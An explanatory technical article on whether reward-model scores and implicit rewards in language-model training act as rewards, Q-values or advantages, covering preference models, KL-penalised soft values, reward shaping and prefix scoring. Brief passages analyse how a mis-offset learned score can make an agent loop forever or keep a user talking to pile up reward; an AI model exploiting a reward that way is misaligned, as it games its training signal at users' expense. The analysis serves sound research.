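# What language-model reward models and implicit rewards encode: reward, Q-value or advantage

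## What are rewards, values and advantages when a model writes text?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that it earns more reward later. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 while the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. Developers apply the same methods to large language models that have already learned to continue ordinary text, mostly to make them more helpful or better at reasoning. No sensor can measure the quality of writing, so the reward often comes from a second language model that has learned to imitate human judgements of quality.

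People who work on language models call several different numbers "rewards", but reinforcement learning uses the term more strictly. A reward is the credit for one action, not counting anything that follows. A value or Q-value is a forecast of how things will go from a given point, and an advantage measures how much better a choice was than the alternatives. Many of the scores that language-model developers call rewards look more like forecasts or comparisons.

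### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program samples one from those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until a special end token is drawn. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for sequential decisions. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. The policy is the model itself, since it gives the probability of each action in a given state.

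In Han and Hu's set-up, every token gets a reward of 0 except the end token, whose reward is the score of the finished response. Reinforcement learning often reduces later rewards by a discount factor, but Lambert notes that work on language models usually omits the discount, so a reward at the five-hundredth token counts as much as an equal reward at the first.

To check the definitions on a small example, suppose every response is two tokens long. The first token is *a* or *b*, and the second is *c* or *d*. A finished response earns a reward of 2 for *ac*, 0 for *ad*, and 1 for either *bc* or *bd*. The reference model is the model before training, and it picks each token with probability 1/2.

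### Return, value, Q-value and advantage

The return is the sum of the rewards along the whole response. Only the last token receives a reward here, so the return of *ac* is 2.

The value of an unfinished text is the return to expect from that point on, if a stated policy continues. If the reference model continues after *a*, it reaches 2 half the time and 0 half the time, so the value after *a* is 1. After *b* the value is also 1, since both endings pay 1. The value at the start is 1 as well, which is just the average reward over all responses to the prompt. (Conventions differ at the other end. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) gives a finished response a value equal to its reward. For Han and Hu the end token has already collected the reward and what remains is worth 0. The example follows Han and Hu.)

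A Q-value attaches to a particular next token: it is the return to expect if that token comes next and the stated policy then takes over. Because appending a token is deterministic, it has a simple form:

Q(text, token) = reward(text, token) + V(text with the token appended)

The advantage is the Q-value minus the value of the point where the choice arose:

A(text, token) = Q(text, token) − V(text)

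When the reference model continues the text, *c* after *a* has a Q-value of 2 and an advantage of +1, while *d* after *a* has a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of −1. The token *c* after *b* earns a reward of 1, but its advantage is 0 because *d* would have earned the same reward. The first token *a* has a reward of 0, a Q-value of 1 and an advantage of 0, and an unlabelled score for it could be any of the three.

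The value of a partial response depends on the policy that continues it. If a weaker policy replaces the reference model and follows *a* with *d* nine times out of ten, the value after *a* falls to 0.2. If the replacement always picks the best token, the value rises to 2. The value after *b* is 1 in every case, so whether *a* is a good opening depends on which policy finishes the response. Similarly, a clever first step in a mathematical proof is worth a lot to a strong prover and perhaps nothing to a weak one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) makes this point about reward models that predict a final score from part of a response. When such a model learns from a fixed dataset, the continuation policy is whatever produced the dataset. During reinforcement learning, the continuation policy shifts as the policy being trained changes.

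The quantities are called "optimal" when the continuation policy is the best possible one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, describe the optimal advantage as how much an action reduces the expected return relative to acting optimally. The optimal advantage is therefore never positive, and in the example it is 0 for *a*, −1 for *b*, and −2 for *d* after *a*.

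Some of the confusion over names arises because the same task can also be described more coarsely. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, distinguish the token-level view above from a completion-level view, in which the prompt is the state and the entire response is a single action. Without discounting, the two views define the same training problem, but reward and Q-value are related differently in each. In the completion-level view, nothing follows the action, so its reward equals its Q-value. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that this equality fails when each token is an action. A score can therefore be a reward for a response without its token-by-token values being rewards for tokens.

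### Scores from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator, human or machine, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links such choices to hidden scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y1) − r(y2))))

If annotators followed this rule with the example's rewards, they would prefer *ac* to *bc* about 73% of the time and *ac* to *ad* about 88% of the time, and would split evenly between *bc* and *bd*. Training uses the same rule to infer rewards from recorded choices. It adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P over the pairs.

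The formula uses only the difference between two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score therefore doesn't change any probability. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 thus means little by itself, and the comparisons don't directly ensure that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another.

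Rafailov and colleagues write the same model at the token level, replacing the single score with the sum of the token rewards. Comparisons of finished responses then constrain only the totals, so two sets of token rewards that divide a total of 2 differently between *a* and *c* fit the data equally well.

### The penalty and the soft value

Once a reward model exists, developers train the policy to score highly on it. Pushing for score alone is risky, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason: the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. So the training objective includes a charge for moving away from the reference model:

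average score − beta × KL(policy, reference model)

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probability for a text to the reference model's, taken over texts that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. Implementations usually spread the KL penalty over the tokens but add the score at the end. The coefficient beta scales the penalty, so a larger beta keeps the policy closer to where it started.

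The price changes what a forecast should contain. A policy that may steer towards good endings, but has to pay for steering, can expect something between the plain average and the best case. The soft value is exactly this amount, and Brown and colleagues give its formula (with tau for beta):

V(text) = beta × log( the reference model's average of exp(Q / beta) )

The average is over possible next tokens, and Q is now the soft Q-value, which includes the penalties for later tokens but not the penalty for the token itself. Rafailov and colleagues use a plain sum over tokens instead of an average because they include the reference model's log-probability in Q, but the resulting value is the same.

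With beta = 1, the soft value after *a* is log((exp(2) + exp(0)) / 2) = 1.434. After *b* it is log((exp(1) + exp(1)) / 2) = 1. At the start it is log((exp(1.434) + exp(1)) / 2) = 1.240.

| Text so far | Value if the reference model continues | Value if the best policy continues, no penalty | Soft value, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2 | 1.240 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1.434 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

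The two openings had equal values under the reference model, but *a* now has the higher value, even though the rewards have not changed. Steering can increase the average reward after *a*, where one ending has a reward of 2 and the other 0, but not after *b*, where both endings have the same reward. The best policy under the penalty picks *c* after *a* with probability 0.881, compared with 0.5 under the reference model. Its average reward is 1.762 and its penalty is 0.328, which leaves a value of 1.434. The exponential in the formula has the same effect because it gives more weight to high outcomes than to low ones.

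How far *a* is ahead depends on beta. At beta = 10, steering is penalized so heavily that the soft value after *a* drops to 1.05, close to the plain average. At beta = 0.1, it is 1.93, close to the maximum. A soft value therefore accounts for the penalty on steering, and anyone who reads it as an ordinary average will overrate openings whose continuations earn uneven rewards.

Under the penalty, the best policy's probability for each token is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp((Q − V) / beta), where Q − V is the soft advantage. At the start, the probability of *a* is therefore 0.607. Rearranging the formula shows that the soft advantage equals beta times the log-probability ratio between the best policy and the reference model. This ratio is one of the scores that people call a reward.

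### Changing the rewards without changing the best policy

Since comparisons fix only totals, it helps to know which changes to the token rewards are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered this for decision processes in general. Choose any function of the state, call it the potential, and add to each reward the change in potential that the action brings about:

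new reward = old reward + potential(next state) − potential(current state)

This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever potential one chooses. When the rewards along a response are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential of a finished response is 0, the new return is the old return minus the potential of the prompt. The return of every response to that prompt therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, with or without the penalty.

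If the potential is the optimal value, the new reward is the old reward plus the value after the token, minus the value before it. The first two terms add up to the Q-value, so the new reward is the Q-value minus the value, which is the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues use this to show that someone who mistakes the optimal advantage for a reward and trains on it still has the right set of optimal policies. Rafailov and colleagues do the same with the penalty included, using the soft value as the potential, and add that the Bradley-Terry probabilities are also unchanged.

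Here is the example with all three sets of token rewards, first token then second.

| Response | Original reward | Optimal advantage, no penalty | Soft advantage, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.194, 0.566 |
| ad | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0.194, −1.434 |
| bc | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | −0.240, 0 |
| bd | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | −0.240, 0 |

Every total is lower than in the second column by the value at the start, which is 2 for the third column and 1.240 for the last. The columns therefore cannot be distinguished by any number of comparisons between finished responses. Their token entries do differ. The original rewards are 0 for both *a* and *b* at the first token, so they give no reason to choose either. The advantages favour *a* immediately, and a policy without a penalty could take the highest entry at each step without looking ahead.

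Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from positive rescaling, may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes more about the task. More changes can be harmless when the task is known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all of them. For example, raising the reward of *ac* from 2 to 3 is not shaping, but *ac* remains the best response. Under the penalty, however, the same change raises the probability of *c* after *a* from 0.881 to 0.953.

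### The scores that share the name

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output that gives a finished response a single number. A prefix score is the number that the same output gives partway through a response. Nikulkov observes that standard training ignores the scores at these positions. An outcome reward model learns from whole responses, typically labeled right or wrong, and in Lambert's account it estimates at every token whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. The implicit reward is beta times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a text to its reference model's probability for the same text. It comes from methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which train the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

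A model's architecture doesn't determine whether its score is a reward, a value or an advantage. Lambert points out that an outcome reward model and a value function can have the same design, with one number per token, but differ in what they predict and where their training targets come from. Brown and colleagues call a reward model's output a "preference score" instead of a "reward".

Giving rewards, Q-values and advantages the same name causes mistakes when people sum them all as if they were rewards. Rewards sum to the return, but Q-values do not. Under the reference model, the two tokens of *ac* have Q-values of 1 and 2, which sum to 3, although the response earns only 2. A long response whose expected return stays high throughout would get a large total simply because it is long. Advantages that all refer to the same policy sum to the return minus the value at the start, so their total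 doesn't show whether the prompt was easy or hopeless.

The name also does not show how long a score stays correct. The reward for *ac* is 2 no matter which policy wrote it. The Q-value of *a* was 1 when the reference model continued the text, but it would be 1.762, before subtracting the penalty, if the policy that is best under the penalty continued it instead. If a developer freezes a Q-value and trains a model against it, the score still describes the old continuation policy after training has replaced that policy.

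## Do people's preferences report reward or regret?

A model fitted to comparisons encodes whatever quantity the annotators used to compare behaviours. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two hidden scores into the probability that an annotator chooses one behaviour over the other, but it doesn't specify what the scores measure. The fitted scores are rewards if annotators choose the behaviour that collected more reward, and closer to advantages if they choose the one with fewer mistakes.

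The debate over whether people's preferences reflect reward or regret developed in work on simulated robots and simple grid games. In these settings, people compare short clips, called segments, that often stop before the task is over. A segment is a run of consecutive states and actions.

### Three accounts of a choice

The three main accounts share one formula:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(score 1 − score 2)

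Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The accounts differ in the score:

- Partial return: the sum of the rewards within the segment.
- Regret: the sum of the optimal advantages within the segment, Q* − V* at each step. This sum is the negative of the regret, so a higher score means less regret.
- Bootstrapped return: the sum of the rewards within the segment, plus V(last state), where V is what the judge expects to follow.

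Most work on learning from preferences assumes that people's preferences reflect partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that this is wrong and proposed regret instead. Their standard illustration is a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps each therefore have the same partial return, −2. If one contains only optimal moves, its regret is 0, while one with only bad moves has a regret of 4, because each bad move loses a point and adds a step to the remaining path to the goal. An annotator who follows partial return is indifferent between them, while one who follows regret prefers the optimal segment about 98% of the time.

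When actions have predictable effects, the values of the intermediate states cancel and the regret score becomes

rewards in the segment + V*(last state) − V*(first state)

A regret-based judge counts the reward collected and also how much the prospects have improved or worsened. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. The car hasn't crashed yet, so it has lost nothing, and partial return ranks it above a car that escapes the wall with a scrape, while regret ranks the escaping car higher.

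The two accounts also differ when outcomes depend on luck. The optimal advantage averages over possible outcomes, so buying a bad lottery ticket has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses. Partial return is higher for the winning ticket, even if buying it was foolish.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose bootstrapped return in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. In their example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid. In one segment, it loses 1 point and moves left. In the other, it loses 2 points and gets closer to the treasure by the ordinary route. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will probably prefer the second segment, but someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot would reappear on the right, will prefer the first. Both people want the same thing and differ only in their beliefs about the grid. In this account, V reflects what the person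 believes, right or wrong. If those beliefs are correct and assume optimal play, the environment is deterministic, and the two segments start in the same state, bootstrapped return and regret predict the same choices.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al.) examines what happens if people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by partial return.

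The training program assigns a number to each step, sums the numbers over each segment, and adjusts them to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choices. The training loss is the same whether the numbers represent rewards or optimal advantages. If people chose based on regret, the best-fitting numbers are the optimal advantages, but the developer calls them rewards and runs reinforcement learning on them.

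Using the optimal advantage as a reward does no harm if the numbers are exact, because it is the original reward after potential-based shaping. Knox and colleagues also prove this directly. The best action in each state scores 0 and no action scores more, so every state has a value of 0 when an agent treats these numbers as rewards. Looking ahead therefore gains nothing, whatever the discount factor. The developer could skip the reinforcement learning and have the agent take the highest-scoring action at every step.

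A learned approximation may not have a best score of exactly 0 in each state, and comparisons between segments of equal length can't correct this. Adding 1.5 to every step's score raises both segments' totals by the same amount, so no probability changes.

The extra 1.5 changes the behaviour of an agent that maximises its total score. In the task with the goal, a step towards the goal has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. After the shift, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping back and forth between two cells now earns 1 point per round trip, indefinitely, so this agent never enters the goal. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action still goes directly to the goal.

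Knox and colleagues trace the problem to loops, paths that end where they began. If any loop has a positive total reward, the agent can collect unlimited reward by never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even in tasks where it should carry on indefinitely. They tested this on 90 very small grids with simulated regret-based preferences, varying the number of comparisons, the segment length and the noise, for 1,080 runs. In just 75 of these runs, using the learned advantage as a reward gave a different result from acting on it directly. The loop totals correctly predicted which use did better in 73 of the 75, and in the other two both uses came close to optimal.

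When the researchers subtracted the highest score in each state from all of that state's scores, so that the best became 0, the two uses performed identically on all 90 grids. They don't recommend this subtraction in practice, because it could change the best policy if people had judged by partial return.

The remedy Knox and colleagues prefer is to keep segments in which the task ends early and pad them with steps that stay in the final state and earn 0. A padded segment has fewer scored steps than an ordinary one, so a constant added to every scored step no longer cancels when the two are compared. On 30 larger random grids, padding significantly improved the policies produced by treating the learned advantage as a reward, except with the smallest training set, which had 300 comparisons. Padding moved the best score in each state towards 0 but not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary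 bias towards or against finishing the task is still frequent.

The mistake can speed up learning. In 100 random grids, a standard learning algorithm found good policies faster with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward. The true reward may come many steps after the decision that earned it, while an advantage scores the decision at the step where it is made. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why methods based on partial return work so well even though partial return describes people's preferences poorly.

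### Learning the policy directly

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, accept the regret account and leave out the reward model altogether. They use a version of reinforcement learning that pays the policy a bonus for randomness, scaled by a coefficient alpha. In that version the optimal advantage has a simple form:

A*(state, action) = alpha × log(best policy's probability of the action)

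This resembles the link between the soft advantage and the log-probability ratio, with a bonus for randomness in place of the penalty for leaving the reference model. Hejna and colleagues substitute it into the regret formula. Ignoring discounting, the training loss for each comparison becomes

−log logistic(alpha × (log-probability of the preferred segment's actions − log-probability of the rejected segment's actions))

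The program can now train the policy directly on the comparisons, much like a classifier. The arbitrary constant also disappears. The probabilities of the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the program can't raise all their logarithms by 1.5. Hejna and colleagues prove that whatever the method learns is the optimal advantage for some reward function. They also prove that, with unlimited regret-based comparisons, the method finds the best policy for the judge's own reward.

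On simulated robot-arm tasks, it matched earlier reinforcement-learning methods while running 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it beat them on five of the six tasks. Limited data is still a problem because many policies can fit the same comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody judged.

Later work has built on the method. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) starts from the same loss and makes the same criticism of partial return. The mathematics holds for anyone whose preferences follow regret, but there is less evidence that people's preferences do than the method's influence might suggest.

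### What people did in the experiments

In the 2022 study, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and ordinary steps cost 1 or 2. Coins and roadblocks changed the cost of some cells. The subjects then compared pairs of short segments. The researchers dropped people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. Since everyone had learned the same rewards, they could compute each segment's partial return and regret and see which predicted the choices better.

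Regret did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return. Random guessing scores 0.69. The margin is modest. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the recorded answer a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 to about 54%. (Subjects could also answer "same", and no model in the comparison can score better than 0.69 on such an answer.)

A more telling test held the difference in partial return fixed. People still tended to prefer the segment whose prospects improved more between its first and last states, with a correlation of at least 0.3. This is hard to explain if people only add up rewards, but it doesn't establish that they judge the quality of decisions. Nothing in this game happened by chance, so someone who disliked mistakes would have given the same answers as someone who looked only at the points collected and the change in prospects.

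Knox and colleagues also used the preferences to learn reward functions. When data were scarce, assuming that preferences reflect regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than assuming they reflect partial return. With about 180 comparisons or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal behaviour. However, the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to improve the results for partial return. Without that part, assuming partial return led to worse behaviour than moving at random.

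In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later tested whether researchers could change which quantity people's preferences reflect. Without intervention, subjects again leaned towards regret. Showing them each segment's regret or partial return shifted their choices towards the displayed quantity, in groups of about 40 people. Training people to calculate either quantity also shifted their choices towards it, in groups of ten. But when subjects trained on one game and then judged another, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

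The most practical experiment changed only the question people were asked. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Each group had nine people. In a version of the game with random teleportation, which makes it possible to distinguish good decisions from good outcomes, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved answers towards the account it was meant to favour.

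These samples are small, and the tasks are very different from judging prose or code. But if one sentence on a form can shift people's answers, then what a reward model encodes depends partly on the instructions annotators received, and a developer can't determine it by studying the model alone.

### When the judge is wrong about the world

Whichever quantity people actually report, regret would be more useful when outcomes depend on luck. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a gamble that either loses 10 or wins some prize, with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A perfectly consistent judge who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether to gamble. A judge who follows regret prefers the gamble,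 win or lose, exactly when the prize is above 10. More generally, they prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons are always enough to identify the best policies, while comparisons based on partial return sometimes aren't.

The proof holds only if the judge knows which decisions are good. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often don't, and that this is one reason to build AI systems. In their treasure example, suppose the judge prefers the robot to go left because they wrongly believe the grid wraps around. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes the judge does too will mistake this false belief for a goal and infer that there is a large reward on the left.

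Bootstrapped return separates a judge's goals from the judge's beliefs by fitting a reward function and a second function, a value function, that captures the beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated judges on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The judges made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from each.

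It took roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 cells. Learning was slower when the judge's value estimates were larger. It was faster when only segments ending in the same state were compared, because both segments then have the same expected future reward, which cancels out.

Bootstrapped return is also the safest of the three assumptions when nobody knows how the judge decides. If the judge uses partial return, the learner can set the expected future to 0 and still find the right reward. But if the judge both follows regret and has false beliefs, none of the three methods reliably recovers what the judge wants.

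I find the objection persuasive for difficult work.

An annotator comparing two half-finished proofs may easily misjudge which one will work out, and a model trained on the assumption that annotators judge perfectly would learn that error as if it reflected the annotator's goals.

### One answer or a whole conversation

The three accounts make identical predictions when an annotator compares single, complete responses to the same prompt, so these comparisons cannot show which account the annotator follows. No reward comes after a response ends, so the bootstrapped return equals the return. Because appending a token is also deterministic, the regret score differs from the return only by V*(prompt), which cancels because both responses start from the same prompt.

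The accounts diverge as soon as the annotator sees unfinished text. In the two-token example, *a* can lead to a reward of 2 or 0, and *b* always leads to 1. Suppose the choice is between these two openings, neither of which has earned anything yet:

| How the annotator judges | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Chance of preferring *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | −1 | 73% |
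| Bootstrapped return, expecting the reference model to continue | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting a weaker policy that follows *a* with *d* nine times in ten | 0.2 | 1 | 31% |

The rewards are the same in every row. An annotator who doubts the writer's ability prefers *b*, while one who judges against perfect play prefers *a*.

Conversations raise the same difficulty because they continue after each reply. When a user asks a vague question, one reply might guess at the meaning and answer, while another asks for clarification. The guess may have a higher partial return because it is more useful right now, but the clarifying question may have lower regret because it leads to a better conversation. Under bootstrapped return, the choice depends on how the annotator expects the user to react.

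Knox and colleagues point out that developers of chat models have usually trained each reply as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If the learned score is a reward for one reply, this training ignores everything that follows, and they find no justification for ignoring it. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, but regret is the more coherent reading of the method. That isn't evidence that the annotators of chat data judged replies by regret.

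Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise note that training on single replies hides the differences between the accounts, and they expect the choice to matter more as language models take on longer tasks. The loop problem suggests one way it could matter. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between replies to the same message, but it does change the totals for conversations of different lengths. If a developer adds up the scores over a whole conversation, the model gets a higher total by keeping the user talking if the scores happen to average +2 per reply, and by ending the conversation early if they average −2.

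## What does an ordinary reward model's score mean?

Annotators comparing finished responses to the same prompt will have the same preferences whether they judge by reward, regret or bootstrapped return. An explicit reward model trained on these comparisons therefore learns to estimate a response's return. But the estimate has no fixed zero, and standard training does not constrain the model's scores for unfinished responses.

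### The zero point

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a tax question, then two poems written for another prompt. Suppose also that two reward models give the same scores, except that the second adds 5 points to every poem.

| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax answer, preferred | 3 | 3 |
| Tax answer, rejected | 1 | 1 |
| Poem, preferred | 2 | 7 |
| Poem, rejected | 0 | 5 |

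Both models give the annotator's choices a probability of 88%, so both have a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.127 per pair, and no number of further comparisons between responses to the same prompt would distinguish them. The extra 5 points matter when someone ranks responses to different prompts together. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses of the four would keep one tax answer and one poem using the first model's scores, but both poems, including the one the annotator rejected, using the second's.

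Much of the reinforcement learning on language models avoids the problem. The group-based methods that *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) builds on sample several responses to one prompt and subtract their mean score from each. The tax answers then get +1 and −1, and so do the poems, whichever reward model is used. If the whole response counts as one action, the mean estimates the value of the prompt, and the difference between a response's score and the mean estimates that response's advantage. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt also avoids the problem, but filtering a training set by score or withholding every response that scores below a fixed threshold does not.

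*ResponseRank* (2025) states that scores are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects the items. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program. When each pair has a single label, the size of the gap between scores also depends partly on how the network generalises and when training stops, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. In simulations with 50 comparisons, the gaps learned by ordinary Bradley-Terry training had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true gaps.

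In practice, the per-prompt offsets are less arbitrary than the theory allows. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept each model's top 30% of the whole pool. On annotators' 0 to 4 helpfulness scale, the kept responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 expected from random selection. Subtracting from each score the mean score of twelve other responses to the same prompt leaves rankings within a prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the kept responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

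The largest loss was in a model trained only on pairwise preferences, an objective that leaves the offset completely free. This is probably because one network scores every prompt. If it has learned to score factual errors lower in one kind of answer, it will probably do the same in others. Subtracting the prompt's mean turned an estimate of the return into something closer to an advantage. The return was more useful for this purpose because some prompts had better answers than others.

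These models are still worst at comparing responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated that allocating places perfectly among the prompts, while keeping each model's rankings within prompts, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting those rankings as well would have added at most about 0.05. Standard benchmarks can't detect this weakness because they compare responses to the same prompt. The researchers also trained small models that differed only in whether the loss included each prompt's mean rating. The models without it ranked responses within a prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3% for the larger size), but the responses they selected were rated 0.12 points lower.

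### Scores before the response ends

A reward model outputs a number at every token, but ordinary training uses only the last one. The model reads from left to right, so the number at the fortieth token depends only on the prompt and the first forty tokens. That number would be useful if it measured how well the response was going, but ordinary training does not directly train it to do so.

Nikulkov tested how well reward models score partial responses by giving them the first half of each response in a pair and checking which half scored higher. Ordinary reward models picked the response that annotators preferred 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With the full responses, the same models picked the preferred one 84% to 94% of the time. An ordinary reward model's prefix score is therefore better described as a by-product with no settled meaning than as a poor estimate of value.

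Nikulkov's remedy, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), keeps the architecture and the data and adds two terms to the loss for each response:

lookahead term = sum over prefixes of (prefix score − final score)²

smoothness term = sum over tokens of (score before the token − score after the token)²

The total loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus 0.01 times the lookahead term and 0.1 times the smoothness term. The lookahead and smoothness terms both treat the later score as a fixed target, so an error moves only the earlier score, towards the later one.

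The lookahead term makes the prefix score an average because of a general property of squared errors. Let Z be the final score, m its mean over all the ways in which the data continue a given prefix, and f the prefix score. Then

average of (Z − f)² = average of (Z − m)² + (m − f)²

The cross term is zero because Z − m averages to zero. The first term doesn't depend on f, so the loss is lowest when f = m. In the two-token example, if the data contain *ac* (final score 2) and *ad* (final score 0) equally often, a prefix score of f after *a* gives an average loss of 1 + (1 − f)², which is lowest at f = 1. This is the value of *a* when the reference model continues from it.

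The smoothness term leads to the same answer by working backwards. Just before the last token, the best score is the mean of the possible final scores. One token earlier, it is the mean of those means, which is again the mean of the final scores, and the same holds for every earlier token. Such a sequence of forecasts is called a martingale, which means that the next forecast equals the present one on average. This result depends on holding the target fixed. If training could move both scores in each difference, the best score would lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so a prefix with a previous score of 0 and an expected next score of 1 would get 0.5 instead of 1.

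Nikulkov's two terms have exactly the forms of the two classic ways to train a value function. Monte Carlo learning moves every earlier forecast towards the final outcome, while temporal-difference learning moves each forecast towards the next one. Here the only reward arrives at the end and there is no discount, so the return from every prefix is the final score. The only difference from the classic methods is that this score is itself an output of the network being trained, so a TCRM prefix score predicts the reward model's own final score, including its mistakes.

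If the prefix scores were exact, the change in score when a token is added would be that token's advantage under the policy that generated the data, and the unknown offset for the prompt would cancel. One network would then give an estimate of the return at the end token, a value at every earlier token, and an advantage from each difference between consecutive scores.

### How close the trained models come

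Nikulkov trained on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, holding out a tenth for testing. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs on which each model scored the preferred response higher. TC-lambda is an earlier method with a similar aim.

| Base model | Full response, ordinary | Full response, TCRM | First half, ordinary | First half, TC-lambda | First half, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
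| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 50.4 | 64.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 52.0 | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 51.1 | 71.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 60.1 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 60.1 | – | 88.9 |

Accuracy on full responses hardly moves, while accuracy on first halves rises a great deal, mostly in the larger models. (An implicit reward trained on the same data did better than TCRM on first halves for three of the four smallest Qwen models, but worse for the largest two and on full responses throughout.)

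The smoothness and lookahead terms work better together than alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the first halves of responses was 61.1% with only the smoothness term, at its usual weight, and 77.9% with only the lookahead term. Raising the lookahead weight from 0.01 to 1 cut accuracy on full responses from 92.7% to 72.8%. Nikulkov says the fixed target slows this decline, but the published ablation figures show the opposite at six of the seven weights tested.

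The 88.9% also depends on an easy dataset. A TCRM model trained and tested on a different set of comparisons, about helpfulness and harmlessness, scored 66.1% on first halves and 72.5% on full responses. An ordinary reward model scored 53.3% on the same first halves.

Nikulkov also tested whether the scores were correct forecasts, which is a stricter test than whether they pick the better half. Early scores were too low for responses that annotators preferred and too high for those they rejected. Even a perfect forecaster would show this error, because it can't know at the start which response will win. The error shrank as the responses went on, but the score often still jumped at the end token, because until then the writer could still have added something right or wrong.

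The third check did find a fault. If the forecasts were correct, their errors shouldn't be predictable from the forecasts, but the two were positively correlated. High prefix scores tended to be followed by even higher final scores, and low ones by even lower, so the forecasts were not extreme enough. Nikulkov accepts that they only approximate the conditional expectation.

### Whose continuation?

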